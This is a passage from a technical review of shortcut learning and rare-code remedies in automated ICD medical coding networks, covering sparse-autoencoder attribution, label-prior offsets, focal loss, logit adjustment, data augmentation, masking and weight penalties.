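The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. If hᵢ is the vector for feature i, then x ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢhᵢ. One feature was active mainly on mentions of atrial fibrillation, and another on words related to depression.

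To find out which codes a feature affects, Wu and colleagues removed it from a token's vector and ran the rest of the network again:

x̃ = x − fᵢhᵢ

They removed the feature and linked it to the codes whose probabilities fell most. This is similar to deleting a word, but it removes only one component of the word's vector. In the wound infection example, the encoder had stored a feature for wounds that fail to heal in the vector for "and", so the attention weight on "and" made sense.

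They tested this idea on 12,891 common words, such as "and" and "the", that had received high attention for some code. With the sparse autoencoder, that code was among the ten most strongly linked to one of the word's active features in 91% of cases. The figure was 61% when they treated each number in the original vector as a feature, and 37% with a random set of features. The 37% for random features shows that the test is fairly easy to pass, but the sparse autoencoder did much better.

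An odd word in an attention list is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on a spurious token, but the information in that word's vector can still be a shortcut. For example, the vector for "and" might contain a feature for diabetes that the network uses to predict high blood pressure. That would explain the attention weight on "and", but diabetes doesn't justify a code for high blood pressure.

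Removing features was hardly more precise than removing whole tokens. When Wu and colleagues removed the features of the most attended tokens, the probability of the highest-ranked code fell by 0.837 on average, and the changes in the probabilities of all other codes added up to 2.57. When they removed the tokens' entire vectors, the top code's probability fell by 0.834 and the other changes added up to 2.64.

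Wu and colleagues also tried adding features to an input of blank tokens. They set one feature at a time to a high value and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. Features from a second type of sparse autoencoder could produce this rise for 3,681 codes, but so could random features. The sparse features were better at affecting related codes. When they used these effects to link features to codes and repeated the test on common words, accuracy was 89% for the sparse features and 26% for the random ones.

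Many features have no clear meaning. Medical experts saw four contexts that strongly activated a feature and one unrelated context, and tried to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded for 49% of features from the first autoencoder and 56% from the second, compared with 44% for random features. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and some features never activate. A concept that appears in only a few notes could easily be missing from the list.

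### Correcting a mistaken link

*DILA* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) built sparse features into the coding network. A matrix links each feature to each code and determines the attention weights, so researchers can inspect what the network has learned about a code without reading individual notes. The links are initialized from the words in each code's official description, so the starting values for rare codes don't depend on how often those codes occur.

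The matrix showed several mistakes, including a link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. The network also often wrongly assigned procedure code 99.20 (injection of platelet inhibitors). One of the code's strongest links was to a feature for trisomy, a chromosome disorder.

Removing the inappropriate links reduced wrongly added codes from 164 to 158, but missed codes rose from 66 to 68. Either the links caused at most a few of the errors, or the network had other ways to make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues tested the correction on only one code and did not examine whether mistaken links are more common for rare codes.

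### A prior that belongs to no word

Even a perfectly faithful list of words can miss a frequency shortcut. In log-odds form, a code's score has two terms:

score = e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the evidence from the text x, and b is the code's offset. Because b is the same for every note, its gradient with respect to any word is zero. It also cancels out when researchers delete a word w:

[e(x) + b] − [e(x∖w) + b] = e(x) − e(x∖w)

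Suppose two networks give the word "psittacosis" its full weight of 9.1 as evidence for A70, but one has an offset that is much too low.

| | Evidence from "psittacosis" | Offset b | Score | Probability of A70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct offset | 9.1 | −8.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Offset too low | 9.1 | −12.0 | −2.9 | 5% |

Both networks rank "psittacosis" first, but the first assigns A70 and the second misses it. A reviewer who saw only the second network's list would conclude that it had processed the note correctly, and would not see why it missed the code.

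Using the gradient of the probability instead of the score doesn't solve the problem. It multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p), which is about 0.21 for the first network and 0.05 for the second. The ranking of the words within each network therefore stays the same.

A network without an explicit offset can still have one in effect. In PLM-ICD, suppose each token vector is the sum of a part m that is the same in every note and a part rₙ that depends on the text. The attention weights for a code add up to 1, so the score for code i becomes

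⟨Lᵢ, Dᵢ⟩ = ⟨Lᵢ, m⟩ + Σₙ Aᵢₙ⟨Lᵢ, rₙ⟩

The first term is the same for every note, so it acts as b. Sparse autoencoders can miss it because they put much of what all vectors share into b_d. Since b_d isn't one of the features, removing features one at a time leaves it in place.

In the modified PLM-ICD that Edin and colleagues used, all codes share the same output weights, so differences in their default scores have to come from where each code's attention goes. A rare code's attention might rest on punctuation that appears in every note and produces a low score. Attribution would then list the punctuation, but readers could not tell that it reflected the code's rarity. Edin and colleagues did not test this possibility.

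Researchers can look for the offset by replacing every token's vector with b_d and recording the probability of each code, although this input is as unnatural as a blank note. It is safer to combine attribution with two of the earlier checks. If the attribution lists match the coders' evidence but the summed probabilities for rare codes are much too low, a deletion test can show whether the offset or the weight on the evidence is the cause.

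## What rebalancing and other remedies change

A remedy for poor scores on rare codes can raise a code's offset, teach the network more about the evidence for the code, or stop it from using words that aren't evidence. Raising the offset doesn't improve how well the network recognizes evidence. It leaves the notes ranked in the same order for that code, so the code's AUC doesn't change. If a remedy raises F1 but not AUC, it has probably just moved the threshold.

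Tangudomkit and colleagues counted 39 uses of remedies for imbalance in the 24 studies they reviewed. Thirteen were changes to the network's architecture, such as hierarchical designs that let related codes share information. Nine were threshold tuning or calibration, and seven were special loss functions. The other ten included undersampling, class weighting, data augmentation and training in stages. They recorded accuracy scores and explanation methods, but not whether anyone had tested for shortcuts. They scored 13 of the 24 studies as reporting no explanation method.

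### Copying notes and weighting codes

Resampling repeats notes that carry a rare code or removes some that don't. If each of the ten A70 (psittacosis) notes appears 100 times in the training data instead of once, A70 has 1,000 positives among 40,990 notes, and its score without text rises from −8.3 to −3.7.

The copies also change how often other codes appear, because each note carries several. In the earlier example, nine of the ten psittacosis patients also had acute respiratory failure (J96.00). Copying their notes raises the share of notes with J96.00 from 10% to 11.9%, although no additional patient had it. Ray, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Segmented Harmonic Loss*, did not use resampling because they consider it ineffective for texts with several labels.

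Class weighting avoids this side effect by multiplying the loss for a code's positive notes by a weight w. In an ideal network, this multiplies the code's odds by w in every note. With w = 100, the likelihood ratio needed to assign A70 falls from about 4,000 to 40. Lowering the unweighted network's threshold for A70 from 50% to about 1% would have the same effect.

Weighting can have a further effect in real networks, which are not ideal. It gives positive examples larger gradients, so a network that would otherwise stop training too early may learn more from them. But neither weighting nor oversampling adds new wording. If only three notes carry a code and all three happen to contain "daughter" and "Tuesday", then 100 copies of each note will contain those words as reliably as they contain the name of the disease.

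### Focal loss

Focal loss, which comes from object detection in photographs, reduces the loss on examples the network already gets right. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Balanced and Recalibrated Network for Medical Code Prediction*, applied it to each code:

FL = −α y (1 − p)^γ log p − (1 − α)(1 − y) p^γ log(1 − p)

As before, p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the coder assigned the code. Sun and colleagues set α to 0.999, which gives positives 999 times the weight of negatives. They set γ to 2, which multiplies the loss on a positive note by 0.01 if the network gives the code a probability of 90%, and by 0.81 if it gives 10%.

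The two settings, α and γ, affect the prior differently. Because α is the same for every code, it raises the scores of I10 (high blood pressure) and A70 equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Without text, that gap is 7.9 under ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2 it shrinks to 2.9, because the best predictions without text become 92% for I10 and 37% for A70. This fits the tuning experiments, in which γ affected the results much more than α did.

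These outputs can no longer be read as probabilities. A network that made no use of the text would output more than 50% for every code that applies to more than one note in 1,000, so the decision threshold has to be chosen to match the training loss.

On the full MIMIC-III code list, focal loss seems to have done more than shift the networks' scores. Sun and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy in two simplified versions of their network. Macro-F1 rose from 9.1% to 10.5% in one and from 7.4% to 10.3% in the other. Macro-averaged AUC also rose, by 0.8 and 1.6 points, so the networks ranked the notes somewhat better. Micro-F1 rose by 1.5 and 5.3 points, so the gain on rare codes did not make results on common codes worse. The better ranking could still come from better use of shortcuts, which the study did not test.

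Ray and colleagues found that focal loss made predictions worse for the rarest codes. They fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on notes labeled with ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, divided the codes into six groups by frequency and calculated micro-F1 for each group.

| Loss | All codes | Most common group | Rarest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 69.87% | 70.74% | 46.03% |
| Focal | 71.42% | 72.97% | 42.50% |
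| Class-balanced focal | 69.91% | 71.01% | 51.87% |
| Segmented harmonic focal | 71.28% | 72.73% | 59.81% |

Focal loss had the best overall score but the worst score on the rarest group of codes, possibly because it gives more weight to hard examples, which can occur in codes of any frequency.

The better results in the last two rows are hard to attribute to rebalancing. Class-balanced loss gives rare codes more weight, but at the setting used here (β = 0.99) the standard formula weights the rarest code less than 20% more heavily than the most common one. That seems too little to explain a nine-point gain over focal loss. The segmented method trains a separate network for each frequency group and reduces the weight of notes that carry only codes from much more common groups. Its gain could come from the separate networks, the weighting or both.

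Even the codes in the rarest group have at least 200 uses, because the team removed codes with fewer, leaving 969 of 9,412. Before splitting the data, they also deleted codes whose official descriptions didn't resemble the text the network received, so the test favors codes that the notes name explicitly.

### Logit adjustment and separate thresholds

Logit adjustment removes the label prior from the scores themselves. Menon and colleagues analyzed it for tasks in which each input has exactly one label. The classifier chooses the label y with the highest value of

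f_y(x) − τ log π_y

Here f_y(x) is the network's original score, π_y is the label's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the version with τ = 1 from Bayes' rule. Subtracting log π_y leaves a score that reflects only how probable the input is under each label. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used the method on snake photographs, where the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five.

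A coding network has a separate sigmoid for each code, so the equivalent correction is to subtract τb from the code's score, where b is the score the code gets without any text. The table shows this correction applied to invented notes. Its last row is for the network that predicts J44.9 (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) from the name of the clinic.

| Code and relevant text | Evidence in the score | No adjustment | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
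|---|---|---|---|---|
| A70, "psittacosis" with the correct weight | 9.1 | 69% | 99% | over 99% |
| A70, "psittacosis" with too little weight | 5.0 | 4% | 70% | 99% |
| A70, pet birds only | 4.6 | 2% | 61% | 99% |
| J44.9, "pulmonary clinic" only | 4.1 | 60% | 90% | 98% |

The adjustment recovers the missed psittacosis case in the second row, but it also assigns A70 to patients whose notes mention only pet birds. These false positives, about 400 in the earlier example, would limit F1 to 0.05 even if the network found all ten psittacosis patients. The network in the second row gives "psittacosis" hardly more weight than pet birds, and changing τ does not alter those weights.

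Correcting the prior also leaves the network's reliance on spurious tokens unchanged. Changing "pulmonary clinic" to "dental clinic" lowers the score of the false J44.9 code by 6.4 both before and after the adjustment. The adjustment raises that code's predicted probability from 60% to 98%.

For very rare codes, the adjustment can make chance words cause false alarms, where before they mainly caused missed codes. Suppose a network has learned a likelihood ratio of 10 for the word "daughter" from the only three notes with a given code. Without adjustment, the low prior keeps the code's probability under 0.1%, so the word has no visible effect. With τ = 1, the word alone raises the probability to 91%, unless something else in the note counts against the code.

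The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) recommends adjusting the model's outputs directly when the class frequencies in the training data are known. Full adjustment suits the error rate averaged over classes, but F1 usually calls for a smaller τ, the parameter that sets the strength of the adjustment.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network of limited capacity may not have learned the accurate probabilities this correction requires. It proposes estimating the network's effective prior from its predictions instead of from the label counts. In the earlier comparison of offsets, the network had an offset of −12.0 for A70 when −8.3 was correct, so subtracting −8.3 leaves an unjustified penalty of 3.7. An estimate based on the network's outputs could reveal this extra penalty, but it couldn't supply whatever evidence the network had failed to learn.

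Setting a separate threshold for each code has the same effect as logit adjustment. Logit adjustment with τ = 1 and a 50% threshold is equivalent to using the unadjusted scores and assigning each code when its probability exceeds its prior, which is 0.025% for A70. Researchers can also tune thresholds on validation notes, but for a rare code the tuned value may depend on a single patient. Tangudomkit and colleagues point out that tuning thresholds can raise macro-F1 without changing what the model has learned about the text.

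### Rebalancing that did not help

In *Creating a computer assisted ICD coding system*, Marcou, Berti-Equille and Novelli (2024) tested four remedies on 58,976 MIMIC-III stays: focal loss, two ways of giving positives more weight, and an L2 penalty that discourages large weights in the last layer. None improved the ranking of codes at any level of the ICD hierarchy, and some made it worse.

The network received only the patient's age, sex and a list of 1,164 drug ingredients marked as prescribed or not. It had no notes, so it couldn't recognize an explicit diagnosis. The measure also matters, because Marcou and colleagues ranked all codes in one list per patient and scored how near the top the correct ones were. If a patient's prescriptions give no evidence about either high blood pressure (I10) or psittacosis (A70), I10 belongs far above A70 because it is more common, and removing the prior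 can only harm the ranking.

Marcou and colleagues' unmodified network used code frequency in its rankings, but it also extracted some information about more than 75% of the codes with 100 or fewer occurrences and ranked some very rare codes in the top ten. They acknowledge that relying on frequency raises doubts about use in other settings. They compared newborn, surgical and medical patients and found the best rankings for newborns, the smallest group. They didn't test whether any remedy made the network less dependent on frequency when the mix of codes changed.

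### Adding notes coded in an older version

If the problem is too few examples, the natural remedy is to add more. Tangudomkit and colleagues found that macro-F1 dropped sharply when a dataset had fewer than ten notes per code on its list, and that architecture mattered less below that ratio. The ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV has fewer than five notes per code.

In May 2026, Liu and Nguyen increased the number of training examples for ICD-10 coding by adding notes labeled with ICD-9 codes. An ordinary coding network learns a separate vector for every code, so training on labels from one version wouldn't directly improve its vectors for codes in the other. Their network instead calculates each vector from the code's official description, so what it learns from one version can carry over to the other. For example, ICD-9 lists psittacosis under an older name, "ornithosis", and training on notes with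 that code may make the network better at recognizing when to assign A70, the ICD-10 code for the same disease. The benefit wasn't guaranteed, because only about a quarter of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10.

| ICD-10 test | Measure | ICD-10 notes only | With ICD-9 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 rare codes | Micro-F1 | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| 18,000 rare codes | Mean average precision | 19.5% | 21.4% |
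| 8,000 frequent codes | Macro-F1 | 27.9% | 29.9% |
| All 26,000 codes | Macro-F1 | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The extra notes carry no ICD-10 labels, so they don't make any ICD-10 code more common. The gains therefore suggest that scarcity is a cause of poor performance on rare codes. But part of the rise in F1 may come from where the model's scores fall relative to the threshold. F1 on rare codes improved by 27%, while mean average precision, which depends only on ranking, improved by 10%. The share of correct codes among the top eight improved by 5%.

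The gain on rare ICD-9 codes was larger, from 7.2% to 10.9%, but less reliable. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover some of the same years and their patient numbers can't be linked, so some test patients may also have been in the training data. Liu and Nguyen found only one patient in the ICD-10 test set who also appeared in the ICD-9 part of MIMIC-IV.

The study reports F1, AUC and ranking scores. Adding notes from the same hospital also adds examples of its templates and of diseases that occur together, so a higher F1 could come partly from the model learning these shortcuts better.

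### Training on short passages

*From Documents to Spans* describes a way to get more examples of rare codes without more patients. A language model first extracted the passage supporting each code from notes with known codes, or reported that there was none. The team kept at most ten different passages per code and added official descriptions and index terms. For codes that still had too few passages, the language model wrote new ones, guided by passages for neighboring codes. It then checked whether each passage sounded natural and justified its code, and replaced those that failed.

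A smaller language model with eight billion parameters learned to assign codes to 200,000 of these passages. It then trained on 248 complete documents, in which it had to quote the evidence before giving each code. This second stage also included passages, and leaving them out lowered the model's micro-F1 on MDACE from 57.2% to 43.8%.

| Training material | MDACE micro-F1 | MDACE macro-F1 | ACI micro-F1 | ACI macro-F1 |
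|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 documents | 47.0% | 24.0% | 47.9% | 15.7% |
| 120,000 documents with quoted evidence | 55.7% | 30.2% | 53.6% | 29.6% |
| 248 documents and 200,000 passages | 57.2% | 32.4% | 67.3% | 41.0% |

On MDACE, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the quoted evidence, and the passages added only 1.5 points of micro-F1. The passages seem to have helped much more on ACI, which comes from outside MIMIC. However, the 248 documents came from the training portions of these two benchmarks, whereas most of the 120,000 came from MIMIC-IV. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning coding habits specific to these benchmarks.

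A cleaner comparison keeps the 248 documents fixed and varies the passages. With the documents alone, macro-F1 on MDACE was 17.9%. It rose to 22.7% with the extracted passages, 27.9% with the synthetic ones and 32.4% after the quality checks. Scores on ACI also improved for codes that appeared in none of the 248 documents, so the model could learn a code from passages and assign it to a full note.

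These gains can't be attributed to relieving scarcity alone, because limiting each code to ten extracted passages also flattens the label prior, giving A70 nearly as many examples as I10. It may reduce reliance on spurious tokens too, since a passage such as "blood tests confirmed psittacosis" doesn't include the name of a clinic. That depends on the passages justifying their codes, and only 77% of the initial ones passed a check for this.

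The study compared the model's quoted evidence with the passages that human coders had marked in MDACE. Adding the training passages raised the share of quotes that overlapped with a marked passage from 67.1% to 74.5%. This overlap is better evidence than F1 that the model uses the relevant text, but the model could quote the right passage and still choose the code for another reason. The study did not test whether deleting the quoted passages changed the codes.

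### Masking words and retraining

Masking targets spurious tokens directly. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried it on a different task, predicting whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. Of the 1,956 hospital stays in their data, 438 ended that day. Doctors sometimes write their discharge plans in the notes, so a network can predict the outcome from words such as "discharge" or "tomorrow" without assessing the patient's recovery.

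The team trained a network and used SHAP, an attribution method, to find the words that contributed most to its predictions. If such a word was also on a prepared list of discharge terms, they replaced it with a mask token in the training notes. For example, they masked "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". They then trained the same kind of network on the masked notes and tested it on notes without masks.

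The new network's probabilities were better calibrated, and it made fewer overconfident predictions of discharge. AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve didn't consistently improve, and the network found fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Cho and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off for removing an invalid cue. Some loss is expected on test notes from the same hospital, because the cue still works there. To show a benefit, the network would have to be tested on notes in which the discharge words don't match the outcome.

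The masks may also have lowered recall. If most masked words were in the notes of patients who went home early, the network could have learned to treat the mask token as a sign of discharge. The test notes contained no masks, so that sign would have been missing. The study doesn't examine this possibility.

Cho and colleagues checked for shortcuts with another SHAP analysis, in which discharge words contributed much less after retraining. This drop was almost certain because the training notes no longer contained those words. They acknowledge that the network may infer a masked word from its context and that some of the words reflect legitimate clinical planning.

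Masking would be harder in medical coding, because the same words can be evidence for one code and a shortcut for another. Masking "type 2 diabetes" to stop the network from using it as a shortcut for I10 would also remove the evidence for E11.9. The network would need a separate mask for each code, and a prepared list of suspected shortcuts would have to cover thousands of codes. The list would also miss words like "daughter" that are associated with a rare code only by chance.

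### Penalizing weights

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss, in the hope that the network will give irrelevant features less weight. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested several such penalties on data with planted shortcuts. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty sums their squares. A third, called EYE, combines the two and favors features that experts know to be relevant. A fourth penalizes features more heavily when their estimated causal effect on the outcome is smaller.

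All four methods worked in simple linear models when the shortcut overlapped only with features already known to be relevant, which were exempt from the L1 and L2 penalties. When the shortcut overlapped with real causes that nobody had identified in advance, L1, L2 and EYE failed and made the model depend more on the shortcut.

Weight penalties can lead a model to rely on a shortcut. Suppose a real clue and a shortcut always occur together, and the model needs a total weight of 4 from them. The L2 penalty is 16 if all the weight is on the real clue but only 8 if it is split evenly, so L2 moves half the weight to the shortcut. The L1 penalty is 4 for every split, so the model can keep the shortcut and drop the real clue without increasing the penalty.

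The causal penalty still worked in these cases, but only because Hong and colleagues specified which feature was the shortcut, setting its effect to 0.001 and every other feature's effect to 1. With real notes, someone would have to know that the clinic's name is irrelevant to J44.9, which is the same knowledge that masking requires. In a small neural network, the penalties were ineffective even in the easy case.

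Results on more realistic data were mixed. In one test, words such as "no" and "never" marked contradictory sentence pairs in training but not in testing. Penalties strong enough to reduce the model's reliance on these words also made its predictions worse. In another test, the team added ten artificial shortcuts to MIMIC-IV data for predicting how long patients stay in intensive care. These shortcuts were closely tied to the outcome in training, and their influence was hard to remove with the penalties. The adversarial training that Edin and colleagues used to improve explanations also penalizes sensitivity to the input but hardly changed coding scores.

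### Which studies checked for shortcuts

Hong and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut directly by recording its weight and, in the synthetic data, varying the shortcut to see how much the output changed. The coding studies mostly measured accuracy.

| Study | Main target | Accuracy measures | Check for shortcut use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Prior | F1, AUC, precision, loss per code | None |
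| Ray and colleagues | Prior | Micro-F1 by code frequency | None |
| Marcou and colleagues | Prior | Ranking, F1, calibration | Ranks compared with code frequency, but not as a test of the remedies |
| Liu and Nguyen | Scarcity | F1, AUC, ranking | None |
| *From Documents to Spans* | Scarcity and evidence | F1 on two benchmarks | Match with coders' evidence |
| Cho and colleagues | Spurious tokens | AUC, precision and recall, calibration | SHAP before and after |
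| Hong and colleagues | Planted shortcuts | AUC, prediction error | Weight on the shortcut, effect of changing it |

For medical coding, researchers could fill this gap by running the earlier test for co-occurrence shortcuts before and after each remedy, using notes with diabetes but no evidence of high blood pressure. They would have to set the thresholds so that the network finds the same share of true I10 cases both times. Otherwise, a remedy that only made the network assign I10 less often overall would appear to have removed the shortcut.
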